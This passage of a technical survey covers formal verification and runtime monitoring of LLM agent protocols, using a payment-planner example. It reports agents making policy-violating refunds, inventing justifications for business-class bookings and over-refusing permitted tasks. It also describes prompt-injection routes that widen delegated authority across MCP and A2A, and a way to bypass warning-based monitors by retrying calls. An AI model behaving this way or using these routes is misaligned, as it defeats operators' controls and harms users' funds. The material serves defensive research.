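The operator could check each new plan before it starts, but the host agent may change the plan during the run, for example when a sub-task fails or the data agent returns its report. If the revised plan leaves out the approval step, the earlier result no longer applies. Xavier and colleagues warn of the same problem in toolkits that let an agent change its workflow during a run. The operator must check the revised plan or forbid the change.

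The ordinary code around the language model is a better target for checking before deployment because it doesn't change from one request to the next. The analyst can assume the language model may choose any plan and check whether the code still prevents a breach. The bank's confirmation token makes the rule about matching approvals hold for every plan. If the token is removed, the checker will find a plan that omits the approval.

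#### Translating plans for a checker

Checking single plans is still useful when an agent writes the whole plan first. Lee and colleagues built VeriPlan (2025) to do this for people who plan everyday tasks with a language model, and tested it in a user study. VeriPlan builds its rules from templates. Ramani and colleagues, at J.P. Morgan, used no templates. They had a language model translate each plan into a model for NuSMV, an established model checker, and write the goal as an LTL formula of the form F goal. NuSMV then checked whether the plan reached its goal.

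Ramani and colleagues compared this method with asking the language model directly whether the plan was valid. Asking directly scored higher with both models tested on F1, which combines precision (the share of accepted plans that are valid) with recall (the share of valid plans that are accepted). With GPT-5, the formal method scored 96.3% and the direct question 99.65%. With the older GPT-4o, the scores were 51.5% and 80%. The formal method also took about three times as long with GPT-5, and in 6.87% of cases it gave no usable result. The scores exclude those cases.

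So the extra step made the verdicts slightly worse. Nearly all of the loss with GPT-5 came from rejecting valid plans, while precision was almost the same for both methods. For a planner that moves money, rejecting a good plan is less serious than accepting a bad one. The formal method also produces a model that a person can inspect. But Ramani and colleagues found several cases in which the checker correctly passed a formal model written by GPT-5 that didn't fully capture the plan's intent.

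### TLA+ and its checker TLC

A2A and MCP are better suited to model checking than plans, because their rules are published and apply to every system that uses them. Researchers have mostly modelled them in TLA+, a specification language that Leslie Lamport designed. A TLA+ specification has a condition for the starting state, a description of the possible steps, and invariants, which must hold in every reachable state. Part of the payment model looks like this:

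```
Init == approved = FALSE /\ paid = 0 /\ record = "not sent"

Retry == record = "failed" /\ paid = 1
         /\ paid' = 2
         /\ record' \in {"completed", "failed"}
         /\ UNCHANGED approved

Next == Approve \/ Send \/ Retry

OnePayment == paid <= 1
```

The symbol `/\` means "and", and `\/` means "or". A primed name, such as `paid'`, is the value after the step. `Retry` can happen only after a failure, when one payment has been made. It raises the number of payments to two, and the record can then take either value. `Approve` and `Send` have similar definitions.

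TLC, the checker for TLA+, needs a finite model, so the analyst sets limits such as three agents and eight messages, and TLC explores every state within them. If an invariant fails, TLC prints the steps that led to the failure. Zheng and Zhang chose it over ProVerif and Tamarin, two established tools for analysing protocols, because those tools concentrate on cryptographic properties such as secrecy. TLC's counterexamples are also easy to turn into tests for real software.

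### AgentRFC's layers and principles

Zheng and Zhang published AgentRFC in March 2026. It describes what a complete agent protocol should specify, in six layers:

1. Transport security.
2. Message format.
3. Sessions and recovery from errors.
4. Identity, capabilities and trust.
5. The meaning of operations, and the user's consent to them.
6. Audit records.

Applying the layers to MCP, A2A, the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) and the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) showed that only transport security was complete in all four. The protocols all inherit it from the encryption that websites use.

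AgentRFC also has eleven security principles, which Zheng and Zhang wrote as TLA+ invariants.

| Principle | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Identity verifiability | Every agent that acts has a verified identity |
| Capability attestation | Cryptography ties each list of capabilities to the agent that declares it |
| Delegation monotonicity | An agent passes on no more authority than it has |
| Prompt integrity | Outside text cannot change the system's instructions |
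| Consent explicitness | The user consents before each sensitive operation |
| Audit completeness | Every operation leaves an audit record |
| Fail-secure defaults | After an error, the system takes the most restrictive course |
| Credential and registry integrity | Closing a session revokes its credentials |
| Wire format integrity | Every message has a defined structure and a valid type |
| Session lifecycle | The rules for sessions cover suspension, resumption and errors |
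| Composition safety | Security properties survive when a system combines protocols |

A principle can become weaker when it is written as an invariant. For example, audit completeness becomes `audit_count ≥ msg_count`, which only compares two totals, so a system that logged one message twice and another not at all would pass.

To build the models, Zheng and Zhang extract each requirement from a protocol's documents (37 from MCP's) and record whether the text says "must", "should" or nothing. They convert these records into TLA+ and use TLC to check each invariant separately, because a combined check would stop at the first failure. The models include the Dolev-Yao attacker, to which Zheng and Zhang add powers such as prompt injection.

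The record of "must" and "should" helps distinguish failures to follow a standard from gaps in its design. MCP's documentation requires servers to sanitise tool outputs, but its official software library doesn't do so and therefore fails to follow the standard. A2A sets no limits on what an agent may delegate, so its failure on delegation is a gap in the design. The rule it breaks is one that Zheng and Zhang think A2A should include.

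Some counterexamples may also come from mistakes in the model or from ambiguous text, and Zheng and Zhang have separate labels for these.

### Protocols alone and in combination

In June 2026, the same two researchers and three others extended this work in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang et al., 2026). They checked the same four protocols and the Agent Client Protocol (ACP-Client), which connects code editors to coding agents, first individually and then in eight pairs.

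The results include fractions such as 7/9 for MCP with A2A, meaning that TLC found a way to violate seven of the nine invariants it checked. A separate list of results for the combinations confirms this reading, with nine security requirements and seven counterexamples for that pair. The fractions for individual protocols were 4/6 for A2A, 7/9 for MCP, 4/7 for ANP, 4/6 for ACP and 5/7 for ACP-Client.

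| Combination | Violated / checked | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| MCP and A2A | 7/9 | Planted text leads to wider authority |
| MCP and MCP | 5/7 | Planted text and trust pass along a chain of servers |
| MCP and ACP | 3/4 | An operation avoids the consent step |
| A2A and ACP | 3/5 | The protocols treat authority differently |
| A2A and A2A | 2/4 | Authority grows where two groups of agents meet |
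| MCP and ACP-Client | 4/6 | Planted text leads to an action on the user's computer |
| ANP and MCP | 3/4 | A verified sender delivers harmful content |
| ANP and A2A | 3/4 | A verified agent delegates too much |

The combinations violated 30 of 43 requirements (70%), and the single protocols violated 24 of 35 (69%). The two sets of requirements differ, so the similar rates don't show that combining protocols makes no difference. The requirements for combinations concern what crosses from one protocol to the other, which a check of a single protocol doesn't cover.

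The bounds were small. The model of MCP with A2A had two sessions, three agents, three capabilities and eight messages, and no run in any model could exceed twelve operations. Zheng and colleagues argue that these bounds are large enough for the attacks they report, which need only a few participants. This is a good reason to trust the counterexamples, since an attack that works with three agents still works when a fourth joins. It is a much weaker reason to believe that the 13 requirements that passed would hold in larger models, because a breach might need a fourth agent or a thirteenth operation.

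#### A flaw between MCP and A2A

The flaw between MCP and A2A arises in the software that connects the two protocols. In the planner, this is the host agent. The attack has three steps:

1. A tool returns text over MCP, and the text contains a planted instruction.
2. The host agent adds the text to the material from which it delegates work.
3. The host agent then delegates over A2A, and the receiving agent ends up with more authority than anyone had granted it.

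In the planner, this could give the data agent the power to order transfers. MCP's records could show the tool's output and A2A's records could show the delegation, but neither protocol covers the step inside the host agent that links them, so the records would not show how the data agent gained that power.

Separate checks of the two protocols also reveal both halves of this flaw, since MCP alone fails on content and A2A alone fails on delegation. If A2A limited what an agent can delegate, the attack would stop at step 3. But an attacker could still use planted text to misuse authority that the receiving agent already has, as in run B, where the transaction agent paid the attacker without any approval.

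Consent is a clearer example of a flaw that arises only when a system combines two protocols. If one protocol requires the user's consent for an operation and another has no consent step, a system that supports both can route the operation through the second. The operation then runs without the user's consent, even though every message follows the rules of the protocol that carries it.

Zheng and colleagues found that no protocol makes anyone responsible for preventing such failures. The operator of a planner that uses MCP and A2A therefore has to write rules for the connection itself, such as "text from a tool never widens an agent's authority".

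### The state machine in A2ABreak

*A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studied only A2A and assumed a more restricted attacker. In its model, every participant, including the attacker, follows all the protocol's requirements and recommendations and turns on every optional safeguard. Any flaw that remains under these conditions can't be the result of careless programming or of an operator leaving a safeguard off.

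Language models turned A2A's specification into 929 short statements, with people checking the output between stages. Only 283 described states or steps. Merging duplicates produced a state machine with 37 states and 76 transitions, from the discovery of an agent to the end of a task.

Lotfi and colleagues looked for flaws with a language model rather than a model checker, although a state machine of this size is easy to search exhaustively. They had the language model examine the state machine for missing safeguards and propose attacks, then tested whether each attack followed valid transitions and whether any rule in the specification prevented it. This method can reveal flaws that no written invariant covers. But finding no flaws gives no assurance that none exist, because the language model may have missed some.

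The process produced 17 candidates, and the automatic test accepted 16. Three authors then reviewed these by hand. They confirmed 11, rejected 4 and found 1 duplicate. Excluding the duplicate, the precision is 11 out of 15, or 73.3%. The reported F1 score of 84.6% is less informative because it implies a recall of 100%, and nobody knows how many flaws A2A has. For comparison, Lotfi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the specification without the state machine. It proposed nine attacks, all of which failed the same tests.

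Three of the confirmed flaws would affect the planner:

- A2A groups related tasks under a shared identifier but doesn't record who owns it. Another authenticated client that knows the identifier could add a task and receive answers based on the first client's data.
- Each agent knows only its immediate caller. When the host agent passes on a request, the transaction agent can't verify who originally made it.
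- An Agent Card can make false claims about an agent's abilities, and no rule requires anyone to check them.

The flaw in Agent Cards seems to contradict Zheng and colleagues, who list A2A as passing the check on capability attestation, but the two checks probably test different things. Attestation, as Zheng and Zhang define it, ties a card to the agent that published it. Lotfi and colleagues examine whether the card's claims are true, which a signature does not guarantee.

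Lotfi and colleagues tested the extraction method on 14 other protocols with known state machines. It recovered 104 of 108 states but only 210 of 297 transitions, even when a language model matched differently worded names. Checking an extracted model could miss an attack that depends on a missing transition, so an operator shouldn't treat the model as complete.

### Confirming findings on real software

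TLC's counterexamples show what a specification permits, but an implementation may be stricter, so Zheng and Zhang replay them on real software. For each protocol, they write an adapter that translates a step in the model, such as "close the session", into a call to the protocol's software library. After each step, the program checks whether the invariant still holds. The March study included 42 such tests, but many details were withheld until the developers had time to respond.

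The June study had 80 tests. Some made the software reach a forbidden state, while others only inspected the source code to confirm that a safeguard was missing. For example, five samples of planted text passed through MCP's official library unchanged. Zheng and colleagues tested ten findings about MCP and A2A by running the software, and nine also appeared in the running software. The web transport layer prevented the tenth, a fault in how MCP handles sessions.

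There is less evidence for combinations. Zheng and colleagues tested only two of the eight combinations on software: two MCP servers in a chain, and MCP with ACP-Client. The flaw between MCP and A2A has so far appeared only in the model. That flaw is still a good reason to inspect the planner's host agent, but whether the attack works depends on how that agent handles text from tools.

Lotfi and colleagues confirmed their findings against the text of the specification and did not test them on running agents. This fits their claim that the rules permit the attacks, but it does not show how many A2A products add their own safeguards. They reported the two flaws they consider most severe, the shared identifiers and the loss of the original caller's identity, to A2A's maintainers, who are working with them on changes to the specification.

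## Monitoring and blocking at run time

A check before deployment can't cover plans that the host agent writes later. A runtime monitor checks events as the system runs and can stop a harmful call before it reaches its tool. Dantas and colleagues, whose main search for studies ended in May 2026, consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, but they found that its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a run. A monitor can cover a run of any length if it stores the right facts.

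### From a formula to a monitor

The rule that each approval covers one transfer was:

G(transfer → Y(¬transfer S approve))

A monitor for this rule doesn't need to keep the log. The only part of the formula that depends on history is ¬transfer S approve, which is true if the user has approved a payment and no transfer has happened since. If we call its value s, the monitor can calculate the new value from the old one when event i arrives:

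sᵢ = approveᵢ ∨ (¬transferᵢ ∧ sᵢ₋₁), with s₀ = false

An approval makes s true, a transfer makes it false, and any other event leaves it unchanged. The rule allows event i to be a transfer only if sᵢ₋₁ is true. The monitor therefore has to store only the current value of s, so it has two states, armed (s is true) and unarmed (s is false).

| State | `approve` arrives | `transfer` arrives | Another event arrives |
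|---|---|---|---|
| Unarmed | Become armed | Block it and stay unarmed | Stay unarmed |
| Armed | Stay armed | Let it through and become unarmed | Stay armed |

The monitor starts unarmed. On the first three runs of the planner, it does the following:

| Event | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `request`: unarmed | `request`: unarmed | `request`: unarmed |
| 2 | `read_web`: unarmed | `read_web`: unarmed | `read_web`: unarmed |
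| 3 | `risk_done`: unarmed | `risk_done`: unarmed | `risk_done`: unarmed |
| 4 | `approve`: armed | `transfer`: **blocked** | `approve`: armed |
| 5 | `transfer`: allowed, now unarmed | | `transfer`: allowed, now unarmed |
| 6 | | | `transfer`: **blocked** |

The attacker gets nothing in run B, and the broker gets paid only once in run C.

A program that checks old logs would need a third state, "violated", which it never leaves. The live monitor doesn't need this state because a transfer it blocks never happens. Xiao and colleagues' monitor, ContrAgent, removes a rejected call from its trace for this reason. If the call stayed, the rule would count as permanently broken, and the monitor would also refuse a transfer that the user approved a minute later.

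In run D, the user approved the broker but the attacker was the payee. To stop this run, the monitor keeps a separate pair of states for each payee, so approving the broker doesn't allow a transfer to the attacker. If approvals are numbered, the monitor keeps a list of unused approvals. Its memory grows with the length of that list, not the log.

Formulas about the future need a different method. The standard one is to compile the formula into an automaton in advance, but ContrAgent instead stores what the rest of the run must still satisfy and rewrites it after each event. For G(request → F report), the remaining requirement after a request is:

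F report ∧ G(request → F report)

Once the report arrives, only the second part remains. If the requirement ever simplifies to "false", the breach is permanent.

This method never reports a permanent breach by mistake, but it can report one late. Suppose the formula also forbids reports after the planner closes the chat. If the planner closes the chat while the user is still waiting, the requirement then includes F report ∧ G ¬report. No continuation can satisfy that, but it isn't literally "false", so the monitor may let the planner close the chat.

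### Between the agent and the tool

In the planner, the monitor sits between the transaction agent and the bank's transfer tool. It receives `approve` events from the code behind the approval button and transfer requests from the transaction agent, and it forwards permitted requests to the bank.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) attaches its monitor to LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents. The monitor intercepts the agent's loop before an action, after a result, and when the agent finishes. It is easy to install but covers only what passes through that loop. If the transaction agent could also run code, a short script could call the bank directly, and the monitor would not detect the transfer. It is safer to give the bank credential to the monitor instead of the agent, so that no payment can bypass the monitor.

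A monitor can also miss calls because another monitor handles them. Suppose the planner has two transaction agents, each with its own monitor, and both monitors receive the approval. Each will allow one transfer, so the broker will be paid twice. To prevent this, the monitors have to share their state, and they have to check it and disarm in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two simultaneous requests could both be allowed before the shared state is disarmed.

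The monitor should disarm when it lets the request through, before the bank answers. Otherwise a lost confirmation would leave it armed and allow run C.

Even a monitor that sees every tool call can't stop an attack that doesn't use one. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded prompt injections from the AgentDojo test suite through ContrAgent. Of the attacks it missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call, and some of these affected only what the agent told the user. In the other 18%, the agent made a harmful call, but each argument was a legitimate value.

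### Why stopping a run can't enforce "eventually"

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies what a monitor can enforce. Xiao and colleagues cite Schneider for the principle that a monitor can enforce a safety property by halting a run at the first forbidden action. The definitions of safety and liveness show why a monitor that can only halt runs can't enforce other kinds of properties.

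At each step, the monitor has seen a finite beginning of the run and must either stop the run or let it continue. Stopping the run rules out every continuation of that beginning. The monitor therefore enforces a safety property, meaning that every run that violates the property has a finite beginning with no acceptable continuation.

A monitor cannot enforce the liveness property G(request → F report) by stopping the run. If it stops the run after a request but before the report, the report will never come, and the monitor has caused the violation. If it lets the run continue, the planner may work forever without reporting, and stopping it at a later step would not help.

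The end of a session offers a partial solution. MENTOR, the system that Anand and colleagues built to enforce company manuals, treats finishing as a tool call named `done` and blocks it while the agent still has a duty to fulfil. For a session with one request, the planner's rule could be:

G(done → O report)

This safety property prevents the planner from finishing without a report, but the planner could still loop until it runs out of money or time.

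ContrAgent reminds the agent of any outstanding duties at the end of a session and records a failure if the agent ignores them. It can also enforce a stricter rule, G(request → X report), by rejecting every action after a request except the report. This is useful when the agent can take the required action immediately, but the planner has to make the investment before it can report.

### Responses to a breach

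When a monitor detects a breach, it can respond in several ways. In the table, the breach is the second transfer in run C.

| Response | What it would mean in run C | Systems that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The monitor rejects the transfer or ends the run | All the systems below |
| Ask a person | The user decides whether to allow a second payment | AgentSpec, ContrAgent |
| Explain | The agent learns that an earlier transfer used the approval | Agent-C, AgentLTL, ContrAgent, MENTOR |
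| Substitute | The agent asks the bank about the first payment instead | AgentSpec, Agent-C, ContrAgent, MENTOR |

Rejecting one call is usually better than ending the run. Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping a run halfway can leave a system in an inconsistent state. The planner might have sent the money to the broker but not yet said what to buy.

Explaining why a call was blocked helps the agent find another way to complete the task. Anand and colleagues found that if the monitor doesn't identify a permitted next step, an agent may repeat a blocked call until it fails the task. ContrAgent's messages therefore include the broken rule, a short reason and, where possible, a suggested next step. Because the agent's model will read these messages, ordinary code should compose them and leave out text from web pages.

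Asking a person works only if the questions are rare and clear. Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Claude and Codex asked the user by default, although they also seemed to use a language model to review some actions. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission policy, and users could not grant it in advance.

A monitor can interrupt the user less often by requesting approval only after a rule has flagged a call. The request also has to include the relevant history. In run C, a user who sees only "Send $1,000 to the broker?" may well agree, since they approved the same payment earlier. The request should add that the planner has already sent $1,000 under that approval.

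### Rules triggered by an event

A rule in AgentSpec has a trigger, a condition and a response. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The rule asks the user to confirm the transfer unless the recipient is a family member. A similar rule for the planner would be:

```
rule @check_payee
trigger Transfer
check !is_approved_payee
enforce user_inspection
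end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Other possible responses are to stop, to carry out a predefined action, or to have the language model re-examine its plan.

AgentSpec has no temporal operators, so a developer has to program the armed and unarmed states by hand. The condition `is_approved_payee` is a Python function that receives the user's request and the run so far, and can use them to look up earlier approvals.

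Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on agents that write code, do household tasks or drive cars. The coding agent received 750 risky instructions and tried to run 422 programs, of which the rules flagged 333 (79%). In two of the 25 risk categories, the agent's code didn't contain the flaw the instructions asked for. Without those categories, the rules flagged 91%, which fits the published claim of over 90%. Wang and colleagues then reviewed the flagged programs as a user would, and let 58 through as harmless. They had written the rules from descriptions of the same risks, so the test shows that AgentSpec works on known risks but gives little evidence about new ones.

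The household agent completed none of its hazardous tasks with the rules in place. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. One rule about what the agent may pour liquid onto prevented 96 hazardous cases.

Wang and colleagues also had o1, an OpenAI model from December 2024, write the rules. Its rules flagged 87.26% of the risky code, but some were crude. For example, o1 turned a guideline about dangerous pouring into a ban on all pouring, which would have stopped the agent from watering a plant.

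### Checks while the model writes a call

Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, can intervene while the model is still writing a tool call. Its language has five predicates:

- `Before` requires an earlier call whenever a certain call occurs;
- `After` requires a later call whenever a certain call occurs;
- `Seq` requires two calls to occur in a given order;
- `Forall` sets a condition for every call to a tool;
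- `Exists` requires at least one call that meets a condition.

If approvals appear in the trace as calls, the planner's rule about matching payees is:

Before(transfer(payee = p), True, approve(payee = q), p == q)

"True" means that the rule applies to every transfer. Run C satisfies this rule because one earlier approval is enough. If each transfer also carries the number of its approval, a second rule can forbid two transfers with the same number:

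¬Seq(transfer(approval = m), True, transfer(approval = n), m == n)

The rules can also refer to facts outside the trace, such as which card a customer used for an order. Agent-C gets these facts through functions that the tool's developers provide, and it assumes that no other process changes them before the call runs. If shop staff can edit orders, for example, a fact could be out of date by then.

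For each proposed call, Agent-C translates the rules and the trace, including the new call, into first-order logic. It then uses the Z3 solver to check whether any continuation could satisfy the rules. If none could, it discards the call and has the model generate another.

How Agent-C retries a call depends on the model. A language model writes in tokens, short pieces of text, and chooses each one from a list of probabilities. With open-weight models, Agent-C can read these probabilities, go back to the start of the call and generate a different call. Commercial providers don't reveal all the probabilities, so Agent-C has to send the whole prompt again, which uses more tokens. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it records an error message that the model receives on its next turn.

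The main test was τ-bench, which has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks in which a language model plays the customer. Utility is the share of tasks that the agent completes while following the policy. Both models in the table date from the second half of 2025.

| Model | Conformance without Agent-C | Conformance with Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
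| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |

The perfect conformance is expected, since Agent-C rejects every call that breaks its formulas, but this result doesn't show that the formulas match what the company wanted. The rise in utility is more informative, because a monitor that blocked every call would also have perfect conformance. After a rejection, the models often found a permitted way to complete the task.

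Instructions alone aren't enough to make an agent follow a policy. In one adversarial task, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account, which the policy forbids. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund even though its prompt contained the policy. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a person.

Open-weight models conformed 37.79% of the time on average without a monitor, 82.27% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. But Agent-C's developers also wrote the AgentSpec rules for this comparison, so part of the gap between the two tools may reflect how well they knew each language.

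The test setup also added a tool, `action_confirmed`, to record confirmations. The planner shouldn't have such a tool, because its approvals have to come from the code behind the approval button, not from the model.

### Warnings and forced stops

Elkoussy and Perez tested how agents react to different degrees of enforcement. Their language, AgentLTL, is a form of first-order temporal logic, so its rules can refer to the inputs and results of earlier calls. Before each call, the monitor adds the call to the trace and checks every rule that an unfinished run can break.

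They compared runs without a monitor to runs with one, under two settings. Under "block-and-warn", the monitor rejects a faulty call with a warning but lets it through if the agent repeats it with the same arguments. Under "soft-block", the monitor ends the run after three breaches of the same rule. The scores below are weighted shares of the rules that each model followed, averaged over 360 runs per setting. All seven are open-weight models from 2025 and 2026.

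| Model | No monitor | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Warnings improved the scores of five of the seven models. Soft-block gave the lowest score for three of them (the paper reports four, which doesn't match its own averages). Elkoussy and Perez attribute the low scores to the fact that an agent can't correct a mistake after the monitor has ended its run.

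These results are better evidence of how models respond to correction than of how to protect money. The tasks used arithmetic tools with meaningless names, and Elkoussy and Perez derived the rules from a correct run of each task, so the rules were far more detailed than a typical company policy.

Block-and-warn would also be unsafe for payments. In run C, the transaction agent could repeat the rejected transfer and the monitor would let it through. Agents rarely repeated a blocked action in this test, but an attacker could plant text instructing an agent to try again after any warning.

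### Contracts between an agent and its environment

A rule in ContrAgent is a contract that pairs an assumption about what the agent's environment must provide with a guarantee of what the agent must do in return, both written in LTLf. In one example from Xiao and colleagues, the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and the guarantee is that the agent keeps refunds within the authorised limit. If a refund goes wrong, the operator can see whether the agent or the policy service was at fault. The monitor blocks any call that would permanently break either part of the contract.

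ContrAgent also searches for contracts that can't all hold in the same run. This check is useful, but it would miss a conflict like the one between the retry rules TL5 and TL14, because a run without any permitted retries satisfies both.

The live test used SOPBench, which gives an agent explicit procedures for seven kinds of customer service, including banking and healthcare. Xiao and colleagues ran 40 tasks of each kind with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025. Success is the share of permitted tasks the agent completed, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks that the agent or the monitor refused.

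| Setting | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% | |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

Prompting made the agent refuse many tasks that the procedure allowed, and the second language model refused even more. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a weaker model, safety fell to 45% under prompting but stayed at 98% under ContrAgent, because ContrAgent's verdicts don't depend on the agent's model.

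This is good evidence that a monitor with accurate rules can outperform both instructions and a model acting as judge. But SOPBench's procedures have a structured form that converts easily into contracts. Most companies have only a written manual, so contracts based on it would probably contain more mistakes.

### Guidance towards the next step

MENTOR starts from a written manual. Anand and colleagues found that agents booking business travel often invented an urgent reason to justify business class, or never booked anything. A monitor that only blocks bad tool calls can't fix the failure to book.

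MENTOR therefore treats the rules as a game between the agent and its environment. The agent chooses a call, the environment chooses the result, and each position in the game records which requirements remain. Before deployment, an algorithm marks the unsafe and progressing calls at each position. A call is unsafe if it breaks a rule immediately or makes a later breach unavoidable, and progressing if it brings the agent closer to fulfilling a duty.

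In the earlier example, closing the chat before sending the report would be unsafe, so MENTOR would block it. If the agent makes a call that is safe but does not advance the task, MENTOR allows it and suggests one that would.

A solver checks the arguments of each call and, if any are not permitted, looks for values that are. For example, if the agent tries to book business class without a valid reason, MENTOR can suggest economy. In run D, a similar check could return the approved broker's account instead of the attacker's.

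MENTOR can give its advice as text in the tool's result. If it can access the model's token probabilities, it can also rule out unsafe calls and make calls that make progress more likely as the model writes.

The weak point is the step that turns natural language into events. A language model labels the user's task and some tool results, for example by deciding whether the user gave an urgent reason, and planted text could mislead the model.

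Anand and colleagues tested MENTOR on three benchmarks covering eight domains. It improved compliance more than the other guards they tested, and small open-weight models with MENTOR followed the manuals better than proprietary models without it. Building the monitor takes work, but only once per manual, so MENTOR suits tasks that an agent performs many times.

ShieldAgent (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) also derives its rules from policy documents. Michael and Roesner describe its policies as linear temporal logic, and Xiao and colleagues say it compiles them into rules with probabilities attached. Michael and Roesner don't count its enforcement as deterministic. They warn that systems that rely on a language model to generate enforcement code can behave differently from run to run and remain open to prompt injection.

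### Comparing the monitors

| System | History that its rules can refer to | Who writes the rules | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec (March 2025) | The run so far, through custom code | Developers, or a language model | 1–3 ms to evaluate the conditions |
| ShieldAgent (2025) | The order of actions | Users supply policies in plain language, and the system converts them | Depends on a language model |
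| Agent-C (December 2025) | Earlier calls, their inputs and results, and the current state of the tools | Developers, or a language model | A solver query for each proposed call, plus any rewritten calls |
| AgentLTL (July 2026) | Earlier calls, their inputs and results | Experts in the task | A check of the run so far before each call |
| ContrAgent (September 2026) | Earlier actions, stored facts and running totals | Developers, or a language model with human review | 0.16 ms per call |
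| MENTOR (October 2026) | Earlier calls and labelled results | Language models, from a manual | One-off construction, then a language model labels the task and some results |

A monitor that uses only ordinary code is rarely too slow to use. The agents in AgentSpec's tests took about 10 to 25 seconds per run, so the few milliseconds added by the monitor made no practical difference. Delays become noticeable when the monitor has to wait for a language model or a person.

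The choice should depend on what the rules have to express. AgentSpec suits a rule about a single action, such as a ban on deleting certain files. For a rule such as "one transfer per approval", a language that can refer to earlier calls is better, because the developer doesn't have to write code to track them. MENTOR is the most useful if the agent must also complete a long procedure.

AgentSpec and ShieldAgent are among the six systems in Michael and Roesner's survey with no stated threat model, so an operator would have to work out which attackers they can withstand. Michael and Roesner also found that none of the 21 systems they reviewed comes with a proof that its enforcement works correctly. A bug in a monitor could let a transfer through, which is a good reason to protect the most dangerous call with the smallest possible monitor. The planner's two-state monitor would take a few dozen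 lines of code, which one person could read and test in full.

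## Specifications with probabilities

A model checker checks whether any run of a model breaks a rule. When an agent may act differently each time it gets the same input, the operator often also needs to know how likely a violation is. Suppose one version of the planner makes an unapproved transfer in half of its runs, and another does so in one run in a million. Both fail the check, so the operator can't use the result to choose between them, or to tell whether a new filter on web pages has made such transfers rarer.

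The verdict can also be too strict. Suppose the host agent keeps asking the bank about a payment until it gets an answer, and each attempt has a 50% chance of success. The CTL formula AF answer is false because every attempt fails on one path. But the chance of ten failures in a row is below 0.1%, and the chance of endless failure is zero.

Neither problem affects a monitor that blocks a forbidden call, since it checks only the current run. Probabilities are more useful for risks that no monitor can block outright, and for warning of a breach before it happens.

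### Markov chains and PCTL

A discrete-time Markov chain is a set of states with a probability on each transition. P(s, t) is the probability that the next state is t when the current state is s. The probabilities of the transitions out of a state add up to 1. These probabilities depend only on the current state and not on how the system got there, which is called the Markov property.

The chain below describes one run of the planner, using invented numbers. Planted text influences the planner in 10% of runs, and in 30% of those the planner makes an unapproved transfer.

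```
start     → hijacked 0.10    clean 0.90
hijacked  → bad      0.30    done  0.70
clean     → done     1.00
```

The run is over once it reaches `bad` or `done`.

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) is a version of CTL for such models. *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic* (2025) explains that PCTL replaces the path quantifiers A and E with a probability operator. The formula P≤p[F bad] is true in a state if the probability of eventually reaching `bad` from there is at most p. PCTL can also limit the number of steps. For example, P≥0.98[F≤20 report] requires at least a 98% chance of a report within 20 steps. In the example with the bank, P≥1[F answer] is true although AF answer is false.

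To check P≤0.01[F bad], let x(s) be the probability of reaching `bad` from state s. It is 1 in `bad` and 0 in any state that can't lead there. For every other state, it is the average over the next states t, weighted by their probabilities:

x(s) = Σₜ P(s, t) · x(t)

x(hijacked) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

x(start) = 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.03

The chance of an unapproved transfer is 3% per run, so the planner breaks the 1% limit. According to the manual for the model checker PRISM, a query that begins with `P=?` returns the probability, while a formula with a limit returns true or false.

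Even if an unapproved transfer is unlikely in any one run, it becomes likely over many runs. If the chance is 3% per run, the chance of at least one unapproved transfer in 100 independent runs is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. To keep that chance below 1%, the limit per run must be about 0.01%. An operator should therefore decide how many runs a limit has to cover before choosing the number.

### Choices and Markov decision processes

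A Markov chain needs a probability for every transition, including those that result from the agent's own decisions. A Markov decision process leaves some of these probabilities unspecified. Each state has a set of available actions, and P(s, a, t) is the probability of moving from s to t after action a. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and each policy determines a probability of a breach.

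Suppose the host agent can get its market news from the open web, where planted text influences it in 10% of runs, or from a paid news service, where this happens in 2%. The chance of an unapproved transfer is then 3% with the open web and 0.6% with the paid service. PRISM's *The P operator* specifies that a formula with a limit must hold for all possible policies. P≤0.01[F bad], which limits the chance of an unapproved transfer to 1%, is therefore false, because the maximum chance, written Pmax, is 3%. The minimum, Pmin, is 0.6%, so the agent could meet the limit if the operator made it use the paid service.

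### Attackers who try again

The 95% figure assumes that runs are independent, so the result of one gives no information about the next. But a planted web page stays online between runs and the same language model reads it each time, so a wording that worked once will probably work again. If the chance of a breach is 3% per run and nothing is known about how the runs are related, the chance of at least one breach in 100 runs could be anywhere from 3% to 100%. It is 3% if either all the runs fail or none do, in which case the user is less likely to suffer any breach but would lose money in all 100 runs if one happened.

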